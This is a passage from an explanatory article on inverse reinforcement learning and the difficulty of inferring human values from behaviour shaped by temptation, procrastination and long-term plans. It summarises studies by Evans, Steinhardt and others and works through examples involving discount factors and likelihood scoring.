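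Over three episodes, the person ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe. A model that did not allow for changing preferences inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and had to treat the cafe visit as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people to judge the same three episodes, and 54% thought that the person preferred the cafe. They present this as support for the model, but the margin of error is 7 points, so the result is hardly distinguishable from an even split. In one experiment, 120 people first saw two episodes that suggested that the person preferred the cafe, and they rated temptation as the best explanation for what the person did next. Without that background, and when the person might not know which places were open, people more often mentioned mistaken beliefs or simple preferences, which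 the model also ranked above temptation.

Procrastination causes a similar problem. In a 2017 essay later reposted on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working on it carries a penalty of 1, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A consistent planner would do the task on the first day or never, but this person waits until the last day.

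After the person had waited six days, a learner that assumed consistent planning with some noise assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finished it on the ninth day, the learner's reward estimate returned to about its starting value, because the learner now attributed the whole record to noise. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring.

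### Long plans seen in short stretches

Some plans take much longer to carry out than the period covered by any record of them. Stuart Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values. Steinhardt and Evans consider this promising but see long-term plans as one of the main obstacles.

The first difficulty is that internet services record short stretches of behaviour from many people, and rarely follow one person for years. If two people are studying today, they may be at different stages of the same plan or have different plans. Even long records have systematic gaps. A website may log years of evenings that a student spends reading course notes, but not the exam they took or the job they got afterwards, so the learner has data on the effort but not its results.

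Second, a wrong explanation can predict nearly as well as the right one. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring tasks predicts the right action on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but if small errors elsewhere in it cause two wrong predictions, it scores 98%, which is lower than the wrong model.

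The comparison between the two models depends on how they are scored. Maximum-likelihood IRL heavily penalises a model for giving a very low probability to an action that was observed. The enjoyment model does best if it gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day, for a total log-likelihood of $99\ln 0.99 + \ln 0.01 = -5.6$. The goal model beats this as long as it gives the observed action a probability of at least 95% each day, which leaves room for some errors. But day 100 must be in the data, because the enjoyment model can fit the first 99 days perfectly.

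Steinhardt and Evans consider a related reply, that people study differently for an exam than for fun, and that a model with the right goal would pick up on these details. They find this reasonable but cite language modelling as a warning. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet tree-based models predicted the next word worse than models that treated text as a plain sequence.

### Does it matter if the predictions are right?

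If the aim is to imitate, a false reward may be good enough. The learner can plan with the same wrong horizon it used to learn the reward, and the two errors cancel as long as the situation stays the same. Xu and colleagues found that when data are scarce, a horizon shorter than the expert's can match the expert's actions better. Skalse and Abate also distinguish imitating people from finding out what they want, and direct their warnings at researchers who use IRL for the second purpose.

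The errors in the discount factor and the reward cancel only if the learner keeps both. In the near-or-far choice, the second learner assumed a discount factor of 0.5 and estimated $L$ at 13.7, when the true values were 0.95 and 2. If the near reward rises from 1 to 5, the person takes it, and the learner correctly predicts this because it values waiting at $13.7/8 = 1.71$. If someone corrects the discount factor to 0.95 but keeps the learned reward, the learner values waiting at 11.8 and wrongly predicts that the person will turn down the 5. As on the ring, giving a learned reward to a planner with better foresight can make the results worse, and in this case it does so even though the new horizon is correct.

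The errors also stop cancelling when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears on day 50, a learner that has inferred that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict another 50 days of them. Observing people in more varied situations can in principle reveal such wrong predictions.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that even this would not be enough for human values. They describe a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the risks or expects to relapse anyway. A model in which he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a wide range of situations, including many that never occur, but an assistant that relied on it might offer him cigarettes. People who know about addiction would not conclude from his behaviour that he values smoking. That knowledge is hard to write down as an assumption about planning,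 and more observations of the same kind would not provide it.

One suggestion is to give more weight to the choices people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period, since these may be closer to what they value. A learner would then have to predict only these choices, without needing a correct account of every impulse and delay. Steinhardt and Evans regard turning this idea into a practical and safe algorithm as an unsolved problem.
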